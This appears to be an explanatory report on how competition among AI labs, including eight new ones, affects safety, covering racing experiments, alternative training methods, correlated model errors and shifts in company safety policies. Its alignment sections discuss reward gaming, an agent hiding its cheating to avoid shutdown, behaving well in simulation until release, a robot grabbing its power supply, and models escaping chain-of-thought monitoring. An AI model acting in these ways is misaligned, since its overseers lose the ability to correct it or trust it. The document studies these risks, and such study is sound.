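The models differ so much that the results don't show how AI in general treats risk. People varied far more from one another than copies of any one model did. GPT-5.4-nano almost matched the human average but didn't reproduce the human mix of strategies.

The detailed results for larger races cover two small OpenAI models. Averaged over all positions in the race, GPT-5-nano was unsafe about 25% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 84%. Both rates are well above those for two-company races, but the two-company rates count only the first five rounds, so the increase may not be due to the extra competitors. The number of unsafe choices also didn't rise steadily from three companies to five. Pham and colleagues conclude that the patterns depend on the model and don't show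 a single effect of adding competitors.

Adding companies also changed the payoffs, because the companies divided a fixed market, as in Han and colleagues' game. If everyone was safe, each company earned less in a larger race, and in a race of five each lost 0.2 points a round. A model that became less safe in a larger race could have been responding to lower profits, to the number of rivals, or to both.

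The effect of falling behind was just as inconsistent. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, much as the human results suggest. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the model was unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%).

The models may not have understood the game well either. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The study is a warning against treating language models as stand-ins for companies, and it provides little evidence of how companies would respond to a new competitor.

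### What a different technology would change

In all of these models and experiments, an added competitor uses the same technology as the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include a cautious public developer, but it differs from the others in its aims, not its method. In Han and colleagues' game, every unsafe team runs the same risk for the same gain in speed. The studies therefore test what happens when a newcomer copies the incumbents, which is the least favourable case for the new labs.

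The omission also affects Gan's totals. Each lab has its own fixed hazard, and the hazards are added together as if the technological correlation between labs were zero. A fourth lab that copied the others would probably add less danger than the table shows. A fourth lab with an unusual method could keep the total from rising only if that method was safer.

Suppose a fourth full-size lab with a safer method joins three incumbents in the fixed-hazard version of Gan's model. The incumbents slow down, which cuts their combined hazard by roughly 7%, but the newcomer races as fast as it can because its own technology is less dangerous. A rough extension of Gan's formulas suggests that the total risk would stay at 75% or below only if the new method carried less than about a fifth of the usual hazard at the same speed.

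That calculation includes only the benefit from the newcomer's own safety record. If the incumbents adopted the newcomer's method, their hazard would fall too, and that reduction could easily outweigh the danger from one more competitor.

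## How different the new labs' methods are

Two of the eight new labs, Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, want to replace the leading companies' method of building AI. Most of the others keep that basic method and change who does the research or who may modify the finished model. The difference matters because a new lab can offer a safer method only if it has a method of its own, and it makes the world less dependent on one method only until its rivals copy it.

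### How the leading companies build a model

A company begins with pretraining. It gathers a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens. The model sees the start of a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Software then compares this guess with the real text and calculates the loss,

loss = −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.1. The software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

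A model can't predict the last line of a proof well without learning some mathematics, so pretraining teaches much more than grammar. But a pretrained model only continues text as people might, so it could respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

The company therefore trains the model further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses, each is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. At first, people provided the scores by judging which of two answers was better. That made chatbots possible, according to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. More recently, reinforcement learning has taught models to solve harder problems in mathematics and programming, where software can often do the scoring by checking whether an answer is right or a program runs. Models trained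 this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

A new lab that relies on reinforcement learning isn't necessarily doing anything unusual. Whether its method is unusual depends on what the system learned beforehand and where its rewards come from.

### Learning from experience

Ineffable plans to train its system without any human text. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which announces Sequoia's investment in the lab, the firm's Huang and Lin write, "No pre-training. No imitation." The system would learn everything from basic movement to science through the consequences of its own actions.

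David Silver, Ineffable's founder, gave the reasons for this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay he wrote with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used most of the human data that can improve a strong model, or soon will, and that a system trained to imitate people can't go far beyond what people know. They prefer the approach of AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that human players then adopted. Their more recent example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trying steps in software that checks proofs.

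The agent they want would keep learning for years, whereas a chatbot typically retains little from one conversation to the next. It would use sensors and machines as well as text, and it could reason in whatever form worked best. Its rewards would come from measured results instead of an expert's opinion of its answers.

Suppose a user asks such an agent for help getting fitter. A neural network turns the request into a scoring rule, perhaps 0.5 points for each hour of sleep and 0.3 points for every thousand steps. Eight hours of sleep and 10,000 steps would then earn 4 + 3, or 7 points. The agent learns which advice raises the score, and if the user complains of exhaustion, the network reduces the weight on steps. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's satisfaction at the top and the measurements below it.

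This route is closer to the incumbents' than Sequoia's description suggests. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* points out that AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's learning algorithm with a pretrained language model. AlphaProof therefore still relied on human data. Silver told WIRED that a language model released in a world that believed the earth was flat would go on believing it. That is a good argument against a model that only imitates, but a weaker one against a model that can run experiments and learn from the results. Silver and Sutton themselves count language models that run code and operate computers as signs that the change has begun.

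Google has pursued the same idea for years. Silver told WIRED that he left DeepMind because the approach deserved its own laboratory rather than "a corner of another place dedicated to LLMs" (large language models). Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that four of the six "cofounders" who joined him in September had also worked at DeepMind. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, Ineffable also trains its systems on Google's cloud. If the method works, Google has the people and the chips to follow quickly.

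Nobody has shown that this approach works outside games and other closed problems. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this kind never moved from simulations with one clear reward to the open-ended real world. Ineffable intends to train its agents in richer simulations, but Silver wouldn't tell WIRED what these will look like. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, benchmark result or demonstration from the company.

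### Predicting abstract states

AMI Labs keeps prediction but changes what the model predicts. Its founder, Yann LeCun, proposed the design in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and proposed combining a predictive model of the world with built-in motivations.

AMI Labs accepts that predicting the next token works very well for language, but says the same approach works badly for data from cameras and other sensors, because much of that data is unpredictable. A model that tries to predict every pixel in a video of a ball rolling across a lawn uses most of its computation to predict blades of grass.

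AMI's models learn to ignore such details. One part, the encoder, turns a video frame into a list of numbers called its abstract state. Another part takes that state and a possible action, such as a push, and predicts the abstract state of a later frame. Training reduces

error = ‖predicted state − actual state‖²,

where the actual state is what the encoder produces once it sees the later frame. The error is easier to reduce if the states record the ball's position and speed and omit the grass. There is also a useless way to reduce it, which is to give every frame the same state. Designers have to add a further rule that keeps the states informative. French Tech Journal, a newsletter that follows AMI, describes a model called LeWorldModel that learns in this way directly from pixels.

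To choose an action, the system considers several plans, predicts the states each would lead to, and picks the plan with the lowest score. In LeCun's 2022 design, the score measures discomfort. A fixed component rates the discomfort of each state, and a second component learns to estimate future discomfort. A language model has no separate components like these, and any goals it has are spread through its parameters.

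This is a real departure, although the encoder and predictor can themselves be transformers. The approach isn't exclusive to AMI. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun told an audience in Paris, "We call this Advanced Machine Intelligence at Meta," so even the new company's name comes from Meta. Google DeepMind also builds world models, but its Genie models have a different task, generating scenes that a user can explore. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) separates renderers, simulators and planners, and AMI mainly wants to build planners. Developers call all three world models, so two companies that both announce a "world model" may have little in common.

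### Less data, automated research and open weights

Flapping Airplanes wants models to learn from far less data. A thirteen-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model learns from more than ten trillion tokens, so there is plenty of room for improvement. How much the resulting system would differ from existing ones depends on the lab's method. Every incumbent would want a more efficient way to train a transformer and could easily adopt it. A method that needed little data could also help with safety, because a developer could check each document and leave out, for example, instructions for making weapons.

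At Discovery Loop and Mirendil, an automated system does the research. It proposes a change to a model, writes the code, trains a small version, measures the result and keeps the change if it helps. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build the same kind of system, with many more chips. Such a system might eventually discover a new kind of AI, but it starts from the existing kind and will keep whatever scores best on the tests its designers chose.

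Of the new labs, Reflection and Thinking Machines differ least from the incumbents in their technical methods. Thinking Machines' Inkling is a transformer, and Reflection plans to use reinforcement learning, which is already standard at the incumbents. Customers can train both labs' open-weight models further on their own data. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, but they keep their best models closed.

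SSI hasn't disclosed its learning method, data, model design or any test results, so it could belong anywhere on this scale. Its public statements are mostly about its goals, although Sutskever has said that today's models generalise much worse than people do, which hints at the problem SSI is working on.

| Lab | What it changes | Incumbents with the same idea | Size of the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
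| Ineffable | Learns from its own actions, without human text | Google | Large |
| AMI | Predicts abstract states and plans with them | Meta | Large |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learns from much less data | All have reason to try | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Discovery Loop, Mirendil | AI carries out the research | OpenAI, Anthropic | Small at first |
| Reflection, Thinking Machines | Customers can run and modify the model | OpenAI and Google, with lesser models | Small |

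The new labs with known totals have raised nearly $18 billion. Ineffable and AMI together have only about $2 billion of that, while SSI has about $8 billion. Most of the money therefore supports either familiar methods or SSI's undisclosed one, so the argument that the new labs add variety depends heavily on what SSI's method is.

### How alike current models are

If several companies train similar models on similar text, their models should make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions both got wrong, because any two good models will agree on most of the right answers.

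Questions on the first leaderboard have three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option 33% of the time if they picked at random. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. On both, the average pair was more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

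Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the first leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different companies give the same wrong answer on 52% of the questions they both get wrong if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Models from unconnected companies seem to become more alike as they improve.

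Some of this agreement may come from the tests. The leaderboards' questions are based on a collection known to contain wrong answer keys. When a key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants fitted vacancies, a task with no answer key, and found the same pattern, though human ratings of applicants are subjective.

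They then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Six employers ranking at random would reject nearly as many, so using the models reduced the variety of 20 employers to about that of six. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because good judges should agree that some applicants are unsuitable, and some employers happened to use the same model.

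Shared errors also weaken the common safety practice of using one model to check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A system from a different technical route might catch mistakes that all the language models miss, if it could understand their output.

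The technological correlation in Choi and colleagues' model is about whether whole systems are safe or unsafe together, which none of these results measures. Two models can choose the same wrong answer about chemistry and still differ in whether they would deceive their developers. But it would be surprising if systems with such similar ordinary mistakes had unrelated dangerous ones. Every model in the study was a language model, so the results suggest that Reflection and Thinking Machines add little variety, but don't show how much Ineffable and AMI would add.

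### Which safety methods carry over

Whatever method a lab uses, it can protect its computers against theft, limit what a system may connect to and test what the system can do before release. Open weights are an exception because customers get their own copies. The developer then can't monitor how they use the model or withdraw it after an accident, and customers can train away its refusals.

Several other methods depend on how a system reasons. Today's leading models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which a person or another model can check for signs of bad intentions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a new and fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They warned that a model may not write down everything that influences its answer, and that developers would lose the method if models began to reason in internal numbers instead of words.

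Ineffable's route could lead directly to AI that doesn't reason in words. Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to discover better ones. They admit that such agents may be harder to interpret. AMI's models predict abstract states, which aren't words either. Engineers could train a decoder to turn these states back into pictures, but it couldn't recover details that the encoder had learned to ignore. The incumbents may also abandon words if another medium works better, and an automated research loop would make that change by itself unless its designers ruled it out.

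An agent that learns only from rewards may also lack the good behaviour that comes from imitating people. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns by reinforcement, argues that this imitation is the main reason language models are fairly well behaved today. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he explains that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, so a model that has read many polite replies will write polite replies. An agent that learns only from rewards may understand politeness perfectly but will be polite only when that brings a reward. Byrnes compares it to a person with no social instincts who watches someone queue for ice cream and learns how to get ice cream, but feels no duty to wait.

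Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed draws the opposite conclusion. He told WIRED that Ineffable's approach may be better for alignment because it depends less on human behaviour. People do lie and grab power, and a model that imitates them could learn to do the same. But Mhatre's firm has invested in Ineffable, and avoiding human vices is not enough to give a system human scruples. Byrnes's argument is stronger. It also applies to the incumbents to some extent, since he thinks language models have already begun to behave worse as developers use more reinforcement learning.

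### Two unproven safety claims

Silver and Sutton say that learning from experience will increase some risks but also bring three safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. Developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. And experiments in the physical world take time, which might slow an AI's efforts to improve itself.

Ineffable's plan to use simulations weakens the last of these, because simulations can run much faster than the real world, and whatever an agent can learn inside one isn't subject to the delay. Silver told WIRED that simulations will also let researchers watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. That should expose bad behavior in a clumsy agent, but a very capable one might work out that it was in a simulation and behave well until it left. A simulation can also be wrong about the world,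 which is why Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* recommends that policymakers ask whether a simulated environment is realistic enough to test a system in.

Byrnes mainly objects to correcting the reward by trial and error. In the fitness example, the agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If that recorded 100,000 steps, the score would jump from 7 points to 34. Researchers handle such tricks today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but it would fail once an agent could foresee the correction. Being switched off would lower the agent's score, so it would have a reason to hide what it was doing.

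In the online discussion of Byrnes's essay, one reader suggested that developers may have to solve most such cheating before they can build extremely capable agents. If so, the tools to prevent it would be ready in time. Another reader replied that fixes tend to work in every case developers test but fail in more extreme ones. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that using AI to supervise AI probably won't help with agents of this kind.

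Silver and Sutton want a reward that people can keep adjusting. LeCun's 2022 paper proposes nearly the reverse, making the basic cost component permanent so that neither learning nor outside interference can change it. This prevents the objective from drifting, but it also means nobody can repair it if it turns out to be wrong. People can repair an adjustable objective, but that gives the agent a reason to influence them.

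LeCun's paper suggests that a robot's cost could fall when it sees joy in people nearby, to encourage empathy, and rise when it is low on energy or in pain. Byrnes replied in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that an AI could lower its cost by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, since they would seem happy. A robot penalized for running low on energy would also have reason to take control of its power supply, in case people declined to recharge it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, proposes changes to LeCun's design that might deal with such problems.

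AMI now describes its safety plan more modestly, as planning a sequence of actions "subject to safety guardrails". One advantage over language models is that software could reject a plan before the machine carries it out. If a robot arm's world model predicts that one path will take two seconds and hit a worker's hand, and another will take three seconds and miss it, a rule against contact leaves only the slower path. The rule protects the worker only if the world model has detected the hand. Engineers can test this thoroughly for a factory robot. It is much harder to write a rule against "harm" for a system that plans in areas where its designers can't foresee what it will do.

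These disagreements rest almost entirely on argument. AMI calls its systems controllable and safe but gives no test results on its page. It does promise to publish its research openly, which would let outsiders check those claims. Byrnes's worst cases are also untested, because no agent of the kind he describes exists yet. His evidence comes from small examples, such as a boat in a video game that scored points by circling instead of finishing the race.

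He also estimates that more than 90% of researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI concentrate on language models. A lab that uses a different method therefore gives up most of the existing safety research and can hire few safety experts who have studied its method. FutureSearch's median forecast for Ineffable's first public result is November 2027, and it thinks the result will most likely involve a game or simulated environment. Success there would show that the agent can learn, but because a game has a fixed score, it wouldn't test whether people can correct the agent's reward after getting it wrong.

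## What happened to safety work when earlier rivals arrived

No new lab has yet come close enough to the frontier to show how the incumbents would respond. Several earlier entrants did, and emails, internal documents and published policies from the time record what followed. The record is incomplete because companies rarely announce that they have cut a test short. If a company does less safety work soon after a rival appears, that is weak evidence that the rival caused the change. The evidence is much stronger if someone inside the company gives the rival as the reason.

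### OpenAI's challenge to DeepMind

OpenAI's founders wanted a competitor to Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this and other emails that became public during Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk seems to have feared DeepMind's power more than its carelessness. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 email in which he objected to its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

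DeepMind's known response to OpenAI was to compete for staff. OpenAI planned to pay its founding members a base salary of $175,000, according to Business Insider, and Altman then heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers. The emails don't show DeepMind doing less safety work. In 2017, researchers from the two labs jointly published a method for training AI on human judgments.

OpenAI was probably too weak in those years to make other labs move faster. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk wanted to make it part of Tesla and wrote that even as part of Tesla, "the probability of being a counterweight to Google is small". OpenAI's founding is therefore a poor test of how a serious competitor affects other labs, and Google felt pressure from it only seven years later.

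### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

Anthropic at first tried not to speed up the race. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI may have hurried anyway. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that word had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that managers soon told staff to launch one of their own within weeks. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

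If The Atlantic's account is right, an incumbent hurried because of a careful entrant that had not yet released anything. The account relies on people inside OpenAI, who may not have known all of management's reasons, but it fits the worry that rivals of secretive labs have to guess how far along those labs are.

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of an incumbent loosening its safety practices under pressure from a rival. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, management declared a "code red". 9to5Google, drawing on The New York Times, reported that Google moved people from its research, Trust and Safety and other teams to work on new AI products before a conference in May. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI. Google also set up a review process called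 the Green Lane to get faster approval from the employees who check that its technology is fair and ethical.

Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March. *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* (Rowe, 2023) summarises reports that employees warned against it in internal messages in February and that the company overruled a risk assessment in March. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an unnamed former employee says that reviewers judged Bard unsafe and that a director edited their responses before passing them to senior leaders. The director has said that she added to the reviewers' list of risks, and that the leaders approved only a limited, experimental launch. The former employee could have a grudge, but Google's own presentation supports the broader claim that it accepted more risk.

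In a 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, explaining that it "still had a lot of issues". Pichai has some reason to play down how far behind Google was. If he is right, though, Google lost a few months it had meant to spend fixing the chatbot because of competition from ChatGPT.

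The damage this did is harder to assess. Bard was too weak to cause a catastrophe, and Fortune notes that Google still had similar problems a year later, when it introduced its first Gemini model, so delaying Bard by a few months might not have fixed them. Some people also defend early release on safety grounds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that some in the field shared OpenAI's view that a company can discover real-world harms only by letting the public use its tools. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but much less so for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

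Three years later, Google's Gemini 3 did so well that OpenAI's Altman declared a "code red" of his own in December 2025. He postponed advertising and several other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. A company under pressure can therefore find people without taking them from safety teams, if it has other projects to postpone. A new lab with one product and little revenue has fewer projects it can postpone.

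### xAI and DeepSeek

Musk's xAI is a more worrying entrant, because its founder had warned about AI for years and its safety record is poor. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He set up xAI the same month. There is no record of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic cutting safety work because of xAI's arrival.

There is some evidence of pressure in the other direction. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it did not publish the safety report that its rivals usually release with new models. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, which published a report the next month. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the criticism prompted the report, and publishing a report is a much smaller concession than delaying a release.

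DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with open weights, arrived in January 2025 and caused more alarm. Altman called it impressive and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched its next reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1, but that launch was on schedule. Three days before R1 appeared, Altman had announced that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks and had thanked the outside researchers who had tested it for safety.

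R1 also made OpenAI a little more open. DeepSeek let users read the model's reasoning, while OpenAI showed only a short summary. Altman promised a more detailed version and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. This is the clearest example of a newcomer improving an incumbent's practice, even though DeepSeek has no published safety framework.

In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI testers who once had months for safety testing now had days. The Decoder mentions that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The change began well before R1, so DeepSeek can't be the main cause. Competition probably contributed, since the testers complained of pressure to release models quickly. But nobody has separated its effect from that of better tools.

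### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies' written policies provide better evidence than reports of rushed tests, because they give reasons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI revised it in April 2025 and added that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would have to

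- confirm that the risks had really changed,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
- judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

There is some logic in this, because if anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second company's refusal to explain it prevents little additional harm. But the last condition is easy to meet. Suppose OpenAI's protection rates 8 out of 10 and a careless newcomer releases a model whose protection rates 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still satisfy the condition, and any other company with a similar clause could then drop too. The third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

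The revision came three months after the release of R1, which fits the clause's description of a rival, but OpenAI didn't name DeepSeek, so only the timing links the two. OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation (Fortune, 2025), a rule that had no connection with rivals' behaviour.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its original policy's pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). It made the change because it feared that if it paused alone, careless rivals would set the pace, though its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says this situation "has not yet arisen".

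Anthropic also blames inconclusive tests, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and later requirements that it might be unable to meet alone. For example, the think tank RAND says no company can currently protect a model from the most capable state hackers without help from national security agencies. Competition was therefore one of several causes, but the company emphasized it. Its statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, mentions "heightened competition" alongside the lack of effective regulation.

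The new policy replaces the old pledge with three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety | Yes |
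| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A new lab could cancel either promise to delay. It would cancel the one in the top row by catching up, much as a close runner-up removes the leader's room for caution in *Racing to the Precipice*. The promise in the middle row applies only if every competitor at the frontier has good safeguards, so a new lab would cancel it by getting there without them. Anthropic also requires strong evidence of those safeguards, so Safe Superintelligence could release Anthropic from that promise by reaching the frontier and keeping its safety programme secret, even if the programme were excellent.

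This is the most direct connection between new developers and weaker safety commitments, though no newcomer has yet tested it. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. That freedom matters only if the company uses it. The old pledge was valuable because it limited the company's choices when pressure to continue would be greatest.

Critics reply that a safety promise is worth little if it lapses when it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's open letter of November 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", also cite the dropped pledge. They argue that Anthropic can't blame the race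 because it is helping to set the pace.

Every developer could use Anthropic's reasoning, and then none would ever pause first, as the critics rightly point out. Anthropic is also right that a pause by one company may not reduce the total danger. But neither point shows that Anthropic had to abandon the pledge before it had evidence of the harm it feared. It could have kept the pledge with an exception for a proven emergency, which is roughly what OpenAI tries to define with its four conditions.

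Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their pause commitments too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of the index's expert graders thinks Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. All four companies were incumbents by then, and they competed mainly with each other. Their retreat shows that competition can weaken safety promises, but it doesn't show that an additional competitor was needed to weaken them.

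### Signs of restraint

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to stop. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, the company described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with new controls that can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

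These pauses count against the strongest claim about racing, that competition keeps any company from stopping alone. OpenAI stopped even though it had close competitors. But each pause lasted two weeks or less, which is a small loss when even the best open-weight models are about three months behind the leaders. The September pause also followed a visible failure. The abandoned pledges were meant for a harder case, in which a company stops for months because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

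The other main evidence for restraint is the "race to the top", in which other companies adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. Anthropic says some have also copied its classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. Companies that run these classifiers give up computing power and sometimes turn away legitimate customers.

Laws now help to keep the frameworks in place. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, and that four of the five weakened their promises to pause over the same period. Competition could explain the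 weaker promises, while regulation explains the fuller frameworks at least as well as companies following a good example does.

### How incumbents and entrants compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has compared developers' safety work several times. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded each company in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, where 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

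The table adds scores from the July 2025 and December 2025 editions. For Google and Meta, the founding year is that of their main AI lab.

| Company | Founded | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 2013 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
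| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | — | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2023 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 2023 | — | — | 0.33 |

The three companies founded in 2023 have the lowest scores, averaging 0.48 compared with 1.67 for the other six. Yet the two highest scores belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which both entered to challenge an incumbent they distrusted. Musk also distrusted the incumbents, but the experts found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, so a founder's fear of AI is evidently a poor guide to how the company will behave.

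The youngest companies may do badly for reasons other than age. Mistral and DeepSeek are much smaller than Google or Meta, and publishing a detailed framework takes staff. The index also relies on what companies disclose, so a company that reveals little can look like one that does little safety work. None of the three newest companies returned the survey. Two of the 37 indicators reward cooperation with the institute itself, one for answering its survey and one for endorsing a statement it organised against superintelligence, but two indicators can explain only a small part of the gap.

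The scores also provide a rough test of whether careless entrants lower the leaders' safety standards. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI's score fell by almost half. The top three companies' scores fell by 0.07 or less, which is too little to mean much, especially as the institute had added two indicators and a new expert. The leaders do not seem to have copied xAI's general practice, although a company could drop one important promise without its average changing much.

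Even the leading companies are poorly prepared for AI that could escape human control. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in this area, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. None of the nine had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the graders, says in the Future of Life Institute's summary that "the capabilities race has become more extreme". A newcomer that matched the leaders would still fall well short of what these experts consider adequate. None of the eight new labs was in the index, because it mainly covers companies with highly capable models already on the market.

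### What happens in other fields

With so few AI companies, it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of competition from everything else that changed. Other fields have thousands of competitors. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and race to publish them first. These biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Researchers can use these measures to check whether the most competitive projects produce worse work.

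Suppose a scientist could make a result 4% more valuable by working on it for another month, but would lose 20% of its value if a rival published first. If there is a 10% chance that a rival will publish during that month, the average loss from waiting is 2%, so waiting is worthwhile. If more rivals join and the chance rises to 25%, the average loss is 5%, so it is better to publish now. In Hill and Stein's model, the most promising projects attract the most entrants, so they should also be the most rushed.

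Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. Proteins that looked more important attracted more competition, and researchers solved their structures faster but at lower quality. Improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971.

Hill and Stein tested whether work on important proteins was lower in quality only because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these scientists' work on important proteins should have suffered just as much. It suffered less, which suggests the race was a cause.

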